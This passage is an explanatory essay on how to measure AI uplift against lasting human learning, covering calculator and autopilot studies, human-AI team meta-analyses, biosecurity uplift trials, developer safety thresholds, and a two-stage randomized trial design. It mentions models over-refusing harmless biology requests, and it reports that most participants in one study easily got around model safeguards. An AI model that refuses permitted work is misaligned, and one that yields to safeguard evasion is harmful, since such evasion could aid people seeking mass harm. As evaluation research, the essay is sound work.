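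Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the main critics of the extended mind, accept in *The bounds of cognition* (2001) that thinking could in principle extend beyond the brain, but argue that nobody has shown an actual case. Clark (2006) quotes their best-known joke, in which someone asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and the answer is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician". The joke illustrates what they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of treating something as part of a thinking system just because it is coupled to one. A person can depend on something at every moment without it being part of them, as a hiker depends on a path.

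Adams and Aizawa add in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that thinking involves *nonderived content*, which is to say that thoughts are about things without anyone assigning them a meaning. The marks "53rd Street" in a notebook refer to a street only because people have agreed how to read them.

The joke about the pencil is unfair to Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto. They count the notebook as part of his mind because the entry guides what he does in the same way that Inga's memory guides her, not merely because he is connected to it. Their argument also doesn't require the notebook to think by itself, since no single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. A defender can give a similar answer about content, because Otto and his notebook together include a brain whose thoughts have meaning of their own. The debate continues, and *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies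 the idea to current systems, saying that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

Someone deciding how to train nurses doesn't have to settle whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. People on both sides of that question expect Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in "The Extended Mind", to find the museum with his notebook and get lost without it. If the notebook is part of his mind, losing it is a more serious harm, which is a reason to find out how badly he would do without it. So even people who accept that an AI can be part of its user's mind need to test how well users do when it is taken away.

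### What happened with calculators and autopilots

Schools had to decide decades ago whether children could rely on calculators. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Students who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved at routine procedures and problem solving. When students used calculators in lessons but were tested without them, the results were mixed, though Ellington found no sign that calculators had held back their skills. She thought researchers still knew too little about how well students retained those skills.

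This is encouraging, but a calculator does less of the work than a chatbot. It does the sum, but the student still has to decide which sum to do. The Turkish students with GPT Base could copy everything, including the choice of method. Ellington's result also doesn't show that schools could stop teaching arithmetic, because it compares ways of teaching mathematics.

Airline pilots are a better guide to what happens to experts after years of help. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and steers the plane along it.

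The pilots' ability to control the plane by hand was mostly intact. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to move the controls, they strayed off course in only 1 of 48 cases. They missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference wasn't significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

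The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight in their heads. Without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 made a significant error during the arrival, the approach or an abandoned landing. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, six didn't fly the published heading afterward, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they tended to go wrong by failing to check the chart and work out what came next.

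Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that would have warned the pilots. When an altimeter failed, 13 of the 16 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 12 had drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off.

The trial had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and its 16 pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers. They may always have made some of these errors, especially at an unfamiliar airport with a copilot told not to offer advice. An older experiment makes loss of skill more plausible. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues reported that pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but got considerably worse at remembering procedures and picturing where they were.

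Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these mental skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they think about something else. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers recorded those thoughts during the test sessions, so the correlation could also mean that some pilots were less attentive that day. If the researchers' explanation is right, supervising an AI assistant would preserve a skill only in people who follow what the assistant is doing.

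### When people still need the ability

People most obviously need their own ability when the tool fails, and a partial failure can be harder to deal with than a complete one. When the 747 pilots broke off a landing with only the autopilot switched off, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew without the other aids too. Casner and colleagues found similar trouble with speed during arrival and suggest that pilots may not have understood how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off. Someone whose AI agent stops halfway through changing a program similarly has to work out what it has already done.

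Access can also end while the tool still works. A student goes into an exam, an employer bans a chatbot over a security concern, or a doctor moves to a clinic that can't afford the system. The person usually has some warning, so the main concern is how quickly they can get the skill back.

Checking the AI's work takes ability too, though how much depends on the task. Anyone who can multiply and add can confirm that x = 5 solves 3x + 5 = 20, even if they couldn't have solved the equation. But a person often needs to know nearly as much to check a diagnosis or a legal argument as to produce one. The developers who learned a programming library with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, which is a bad sign for their ability to check the AI's work.

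Finally, people have to decide which tasks to give the AI. This requires knowing how good the AI is at a task and how good they are at it themselves. Someone who has stopped doing the work has little way of finding out how good they are.

### What would show that a skill can safely go

Every skill costs time to maintain, so keeping all of them isn't sensible. Let p be the chance per year that someone needs the skill and doesn't have the tool, L the extra loss if they lack the skill at that moment, and c the yearly cost of staying in practice. Practice pays for itself when

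p × L > c

Suppose a bookkeeper's software fails on two days a year, and each failure costs €150 because the bookkeeper can't do the sums by hand. The expected loss is €300 a year. If staying in practice takes 20 hours a year at €30 an hour, it costs €600, so the bookkeeper should let the skill lapse. Now suppose a pilot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having to navigate without the computer in an emergency, and failing would cost €500 million. The expected loss is €50,000 a year, which justifies many hours of simulator practice.

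Service records can show how often a tool stops working, but not how often it gives wrong answers that nobody notices. To estimate L, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to stop practising and others to continue, wait for months, and then take the tool away or plant errors in its output. The instrument failures in the pilot study are a good model for such a test, though that study lacked the comparison group. Researchers should also measure how long people take to relearn the skill, because losing it is a small problem if they can recover it in an afternoon and have the time to do so.

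A further test for students is whether those who never learned the skill do as well at whatever comes next. A student who can't add fractions may do fine with a calculator until algebra requires the same steps with letters. Evidence about one tool also goes out of date when the tool changes, and AI models change much faster than calculators did.

### What does the person add?

If we judge the person and the AI as a pair, we also have to ask whether the pair does better than the AI by itself. Most uplift studies can't answer this because they never test the AI alone. Let A be the AI's own score on the same tasks. Then the uplift for people who haven't practised with the AI splits into two parts:

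Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = [A − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) − A]

The first bracket is the AI's lead over people working alone, and the second is what people add to the AI's own performance. Either can be negative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments that show why the split matters. The researchers kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of these tasks.

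| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | AI's lead over people | Added by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | 18 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | −8 | 17 |

The uplift is larger for the hotel reviews, even though people made the AI's results worse on that task and contributed a great deal on the bird task. A study that reported only the uplift would make the hotel task look like the more successful partnership.

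When the pair does as well as the AI alone, the last column is zero and the uplift equals the AI's lead over the participants. Suppose an AI scores 80% and everyone copies its answers. Beginners who would have scored 30% alone show an uplift of 50 points, and experts who would have scored 75% show an uplift of 5. The beginners do benefit, because they can now get answers they couldn't get before, but their uplift isn't evidence that they worked well with the AI. Likewise, when novices use a chatbot for biology questions it could answer without them, their uplift may reflect only the chatbot's ability.

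### How pairs compare with the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People with AI beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

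A small part of the shortfall may come from the calculation. If people and AI are equal, whichever has the higher measured score was probably a little lucky, so the pair has to beat a baseline that is slightly too high. When each score is as uncertain as an average from 50 people, this raises the baseline by at most about 0.08 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments also came before today's leading language models, and that most used simpler systems that sort things into categories.

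Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without eight unusual experiments, the second figure drops to 0.20, which is still clearly different from zero. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell what the people added in the rest.

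AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company rechecked another 30. The model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but a sample that small can't rule out errors in up to about 10% of papers. The researchers warn that different models may make the same mistakes. They could check the agents' work themselves partly because they had done this kind of review before.

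Human-AI pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that people lose points mainly by overruling a better AI or accepting a worse one, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

### Can people learn to add more?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these averages are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They found that a typical study in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave people feedback on whether their answers were right, and without it, people will find it hard to learn when to trust the AI.

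In studies where people got feedback, human-AI pairs beat the better of the two working alone by 0.12 standard deviations. In studies without feedback, they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. But that gain rests on only 24 effect sizes, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. The idea that feedback helps is plausible and easy to test. If it is right, people could contribute more after a few weeks with an AI, provided they find out through their work when they have been wrong.

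People can also add something without being as good as the AI, as long as they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either alone. Suppose two doctors and an AI each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If they make their mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if all three always make the same mistakes.

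Unassisted ability is valuable even when the AI is always available, because a doctor who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's can catch some errors that a doctor who relies on the AI's opinion would miss. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths on days without AI may have been losing some of their ability to form an independent opinion.

The AI's score when working alone depends partly on who writes its instructions. A researcher who has spent a week improving them will get more from a model than a participant who types the first thing that comes to mind. If a participant and the AI together then do worse than the AI alone, part of the gap reflects the researcher's skill. A fair comparison would report the AI's score both with the researcher's best instructions and with simple ones like those participants write. Researchers can't score the AI alone on some tasks, such as examining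 a patient or carrying out an experiment, because it can't do them by itself. They can still test it on the parts it can do, such as planning the experiment.

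## What should studies of dangerous capabilities count as uplift?

AI companies and governments test models for *dangerous capabilities*, abilities that could help people do severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In these tests, whether the ability belongs to the person or to the AI seems to matter much less than it does to an employer, who needs staff to do good work week after week. Someone who wants to cause mass harm with AI may have to succeed only once, and victims are no safer if the attacker couldn't have managed alone.

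### Why safety policies focus on novices

Making a biological weapon has always taken rare expertise. Part of it is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up by doing the work and can't easily write down. If AI could supply that expertise, many more people might be able to make one. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its next models to pose a high risk of "novice uplift", meaning help for people with little or no scientific training.

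An example with invented numbers shows why novices matter. Suppose one expert and 100 novices want to cause a disaster. The expert has a 20% chance of success and each novice has a 0.01% chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 from the expert and 0.01 from all the novices together. If AI raised each novice's chance to 1%, the expected number from the novices would rise to 1. The novices as a group would then be a bigger danger than the expert, even though each of them would still be far less able.

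Companies' safety policies set thresholds for when a model needs stronger protections. The table paraphrases four. Two are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and two are from OpenAI, which applied one to its ChatGPT agent and used the other to assess the cyber abilities of its Astra model.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
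| OpenAI, "High" in biology and chemistry | A novice | Creating severe biological harm |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a known type of weapon and using it, with potentially catastrophic results |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Developing and using a new type of weapon |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who only states a goal | Breaking into well-protected systems |

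The first three thresholds concern what people can do with AI assistance, so a model would cross them even if its users forgot everything the next day. The cybersecurity threshold mainly concerns what the AI can do by itself, so testing it doesn't require a study of people.

None of the thresholds defines how much help is too much. OpenAI's policy refers to a model that could "meaningfully" help a novice, and Anthropic's to one that could "significantly" help people with basic training. When OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, it said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Anthropic has also treated its recent models as CB-1 without being sure that they are. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company's policy has since February 2026 put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and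 more on an overall assessment of risk.

Caution makes sense when the evidence is poor and the harm could be enormous, but vague thresholds make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a trial's result should change anything. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would show that it doesn't.

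### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on biology, which the organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and gave no instructions on how to do the tasks.

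All participants could use the internet. Half of them, chosen at random, also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of finishing or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

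AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values. Hong and colleagues also didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so the result is promising but not firm evidence that AI helped.

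Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish it.

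A ratio for one task can also understate the effect on a whole project. If a project needed three such tasks and AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The trial showed no sign of this compounding; the model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up at every later step. A separate analysis of how far people got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

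Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. Any disappointment in the group without AI would have made AI look more useful, but the trial still found no significant difference in completion.

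In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group. The AI users may have learned a technique they would still have a year later, or followed advice they would have to ask for again. We can't tell which from the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) but not Y(1,0). They collected their last data on the final day of the study and report no test in which the AI group worked without AI.

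### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains with models of about the same age. *Dual-use* work can serve both research and weapons, and *in silico* work is done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer design and coding tasks. Novices with AI scored higher than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks.

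Zhang and colleagues say that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an *odds ratio*, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A novice who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or being right about 18% of the time. So accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level, which is still a large gain. For someone who started at 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

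They also tested AI models by themselves, so for some tests we can see what the novices added. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Added by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 (best model) | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 (best model) | −18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model) | 6.7 |

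On the pathogen test, novices without AI scored 10.4% and experts without AI scored 31.0%. AI raised the novices' score by 30.9 points, enough to beat the experts, but the average model alone outscored novices by nearly as much. Novices appear to have improved on the models' own performance only on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult questions. But a few participants found questions from that test posted online, so this advantage may not come from working well with the AI.

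The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without AI, so the study has the carry-over problem of a crossover trial. If they learned biology from the AI, the measured uplift would be too small. Nobody in that group worked without AI throughout, so the study can't show whether this happened.

The computer study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, most likely because an AI can answer a written question by itself and a novice only has to pass the answer on, while in the laboratory somebody still has to keep the cells alive. The participants and tests also differed in many ways, but newer models can't explain the gap, since both studies used models from around mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also found that models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

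*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise calls the evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on how much people already know. The Active Site trial didn't find that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it couldn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

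### What developers test before a release

AI companies also run their own studies. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on plans for a biological catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that card, experts judged none of the plans from the second trial to be both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

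Much of the human testing in the September card for Mythos 5.1 measures uplift by expert ratings rather than as a difference between two groups. Anthropic asked experts to work with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists, two thought the model was about as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

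In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists. This suggests AI can narrow the gap between generalists and specialists. But every team had AI, so the size of the gap without it is unknown, and five teams are too few for a firm comparison.

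Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar figures from November. In two new exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

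These people were guessing how they would have done without AI, as the METR developers were when they misjudged their own speed. People asked to do unfamiliar work in two days are probably right that AI helped them a lot, but we can't tell from their answers how much. A few teams given the same task without AI would be a much better comparison.

The exercises also ended with written plans, which might fail in a laboratory even if they scored well. No plan in the November exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't reach CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind.

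Outsiders can't easily check such studies. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's trial of Claude 4's help with bioweapons planning. They consider the trial potentially valuable, but less so if nobody else can examine its methods. Publishing every detail could help an attacker, so they suggest that companies show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

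### Why assisted performance comes first

In a single attack, a weapon is just as dangerous if its maker could not have built it without AI. Studies should therefore first measure Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the difference between what people can do with AI after practising with it and what they can do with other tools. Testing people who are new to the AI could understate the danger, because an attacker may have months to learn how to use it.

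A lasting loss of ability would worry a teacher whose students had practised with AI, but it would be good news if it happened to would-be attackers, because cutting off their AI would then leave them less dangerous than if they had never had it. Nobody should count on such a loss, though, because attackers can choose how they use AI, and the students in Contractor and Reyes' study who used AI to write an essay did better on later tests without it.

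A "single act" may also take months. Anthropic describes the dangerous projects it worries about as long chains of difficult steps with many points of failure. Over those months, the person may lose access to the AI, have to build skills it can't supply, or reach a step where it doesn't help. In each case, what they have learned could matter too.

### When the AI is taken away

Companies sometimes cut off people's access to AI models and sometimes loosen restrictions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic reduced that model's biology blocks by about 85% to stop it refusing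 harmless requests, while still barring dual-use work.

Blocking someone's access to an AI takes away its help but not what they have already learned from it. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project with the internet and a 6% chance with AI. If they learn nothing lasting from the AI, a block returns their chance to 2%. If they learn enough to have a 5% chance without it, a block only lowers their chance from 6% to 5%. A company that knew the second case was closer to the truth would have more reason to refuse the first suspicious request instead of waiting for a clear pattern.

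One objection is that a determined person would switch to another AI. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting around the models' safeguards. Participants may not have mentioned every difficulty, but this suggests that the safeguards often failed. A company also usually can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download. Lasting gain therefore matters most when the blocked model is much better than anything else the person can get.

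People can also save an AI's answers and keep using them after they lose access to it. A withdrawal test meant to show what blocking access would achieve should therefore let participants keep their notes. A test without notes measures what people have learned, but it would probably make blocking look more effective than it is.

The CBS case involved scientists, and blocking them couldn't remove the expertise they had before using Claude. A trial with novices wouldn't show how much scientists like them gain from AI. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a different group from the beginners in the Active Site trial.

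### Hands-on skill and problems the AI can't solve

Some skills take weeks to build even with good advice. In the Active Site trial, AI could explain a technique, but participants had to carry it out themselves, so even their assisted performance depended partly on what they had learned to do.

This weakens the case for a separate withdrawal test. If the AI stays available and a trial lasts as long as a real project would, the final result already includes any effect of learning, so researchers could get most of what they need by running longer trials. An eight-week trial is much better in this respect than an afternoon of written questions, though it may still be too short for novices to master the hardest tasks.

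A withdrawal test, which measures what people can do without AI, is useful when researchers want to predict what happens after the trial. Someone who has acquired a practical skill can use it in a second project or teach it to others. The test would also show whether people had been following instructions without understanding them, which might help at first and slow them down later. This could explain why the AI group led in the early steps but not in completing the core tasks, although so few people finished that chance is an equally good explanation.

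Automation may eventually make hands-on skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists the operation of automated laboratories among its concerns about AI. If a machine could do the physical work reliably, a novice would need to learn much less, and assisted performance would again be nearly all that mattered.

An available AI may also fail to help because it refuses a request, lacks the necessary knowledge or confidently gives a wrong answer. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and guessed at figures, and that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. Someone who had learned the subject from the AI might also catch more of them, in which case their lasting gain would make them better at using it.

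The brain-training trials found only weak evidence for far transfer, which suggests that a novice who has learned one laboratory technique with AI probably won't be much better at an unrelated part of the project. But brain training doesn't teach a subject, and months of study with a good AI tutor could teach someone a great deal of biology. To find out, researchers would have to test people without AI on tasks they hadn't practised, including finding the mistakes in a plan.

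Lasting gain is therefore most worth measuring when a company expects to block people partway through a project. A longer trial would answer most of the question for hands-on skill, but researchers don't yet know whether people learn enough to make a difference on problems that the AI can't solve.

### Why last year's result doesn't limit next year's

The upper limit of 2.62 in the Active Site trial applies to a typical task, novices with little training in using AI, and models available in the summer of 2025. The interval reflects chance differences between participants, so it doesn't limit how much a different model could help.

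A small improvement in a model can also have a large effect if it removes a bottleneck. Suppose a project has three steps, and a novice with internet access has a 90% chance of completing the first, 10% for the second and 50% for the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5%. An AI that makes the first step certain raises this to only 5%, and a trial would almost certainly miss the difference. If the next model also raises the chance at the second step to 40%, the chance of completing all three rises to 20%.

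This resembles what Hong and colleagues saw. AI helped people start their tasks, but its mistakes about DNA held them back in one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and that people will probably get better at using AI. They don't think their result should be used to estimate the worst the most advanced AI could do.

Higher test scores don't prove that uplift has grown. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts averaged 22%. But a leading model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on that test by 2025, and the novices in the Active Site trial gained little from models of that period. Only another trial with people in a laboratory could show whether novices now gain more.

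Such trials take longer than the gap between model releases. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later. The company says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because they are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. That is reasonable for one small improvement, but several small improvements can add up to a large one. A developer that skips trials should therefore compare each new model with the last one it tested in an uplift trial, not just with the previous model.

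## How can one study separate the AI's contribution from lasting learning?

Most trials of AI leave out at least one of the two comparisons needed. The Active Site trial never tested people without AI after they had practised with it, and the Turkish school experiment never let students use AI in the exam. One study can make both comparisons if it randomizes people twice, first to practise with or without AI and then to take a test with or without it.

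*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) offers a detailed plan for such a study. It concerns people who use AI to check whether claims are true, but most of it works for other skills too. The following example applies the plan, with some additions, to an imaginary nursing school that wants to know whether an AI assistant helps trainees learn to calculate drug doses.

### Building the study step by step

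| Step | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Every trainee takes a baseline test without AI | Mistaking a difference that was already there for an effect of practice |
| The school randomly assigns trainees to practise with the AI, a textbook, or a website of worked examples that looks just as promising | Mistaking the kind of person who chooses AI, or the excitement of getting something new, for the effect of AI |
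| Trainees predict their scores before practice and again before the test | Overlooking hope or discouragement as a cause of the result |
| The school randomly assigns half of each practice group to take the test with AI and half without | Mistaking the AI's help on the day for learning |
| The AI takes the same test alone | Crediting trainees with the AI's ability |
| The test includes both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem | Mistaking a narrow skill for a broad one |
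| Every trainee takes another test without AI six weeks later | Mistaking a temporary effect for a lasting one |

A study needs the comparison groups as well as the baseline. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that people in the comparison group change over time too. If trainees who practise with AI improve from 50 to 60 while the textbook group improves from 50 to 66, the AI group has learned something, but less than it would have with the textbook.

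What the AI is compared with matters just as much. In Trattner's example, people later get 70% of answers right after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. Practising with AI is then no better than practising without it, but 10 points better than no extra practice. Without the no-practice group, researchers might wrongly conclude that the AI had taught people nothing.

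The website should also look as much like the AI assistant as possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a better page design for a benefit of AI. Liu and colleagues did something similar with the sidebar they gave their control group.

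The predictions before practice show whether trainees expect the website to help as much as the AI. Researchers should be careful with the later predictions, because a trainee who has learned a lot will rightly expect a higher score. Adjusting the results for that expectation would remove part of the learning the study is meant to measure.

The test needs new problems, and each problem set should be the baseline for some trainees and the final test for others. If set A is always the baseline and set B is always the final test, an easier set B will look like learning. New dose calculations of the kind the trainees have practised would test near transfer, while finding a mistake in a colleague's prescription would test farther transfer.

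The first test can affect the one six weeks later, since trainees who take it with AI get one more lesson from the AI. Trattner suggests randomly excusing some people from the first test and using their later scores to estimate the effect of practice alone. This solves the problem but requires more participants.

### What the four groups show

Apart from the website group, the first test produces four groups. Because the school assigned both the practice and the test at random, each group's average estimates one of the four scores Y(p,t) from the first section, where p indicates whether the practice was with AI and t indicates whether the test was. The invented scores in that section were 60, 78, 54 and 82.

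| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did practising with AI leave people better or worse on their own? | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | −6 |
| How much does AI help people who have practised with it? | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 28 |
| How much does AI help people who are new to it? | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 18 |
| Did people get better at using the AI? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 4 |
| Does practice with AI change how much AI helps? | 28 − 18 | 10 |

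The last row is an interaction, a difference between two differences. In his plan, Trattner calls the first two rows the Epistemic Transfer Effect, which he measures after a delay, and the Tool-Removal Cost. He warns that the second name can mislead, because a large value doesn't mean anyone has lost a skill.

A standard analysis of such a study also reports a "main effect" of practice, which averages the effects on the two kinds of test. Here, practising with AI lowered scores by 6 on the test without AI and raised them by 4 on the test with AI, so the main effect is −1. A researcher who reported only the main effect would conclude that practising with AI made almost no difference. The lasting gain has to be measured in the people who took the test without AI.

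### How many people the study needs

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two equal groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the power, and d is the effect in standard deviations. For d = 0.2, about the size of the loss in the Turkish school experiment, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group, or 784 in all. All 784 have to take the test without AI. If half of each practice group takes it with AI, the school needs 1,568 trainees.

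Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a simple difference because all four group averages contribute random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations requires 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all. A simple difference of the same size requires a quarter as many. The interaction in the invented example is 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, or 0.5 standard deviations, so about 500 people in all would be enough.

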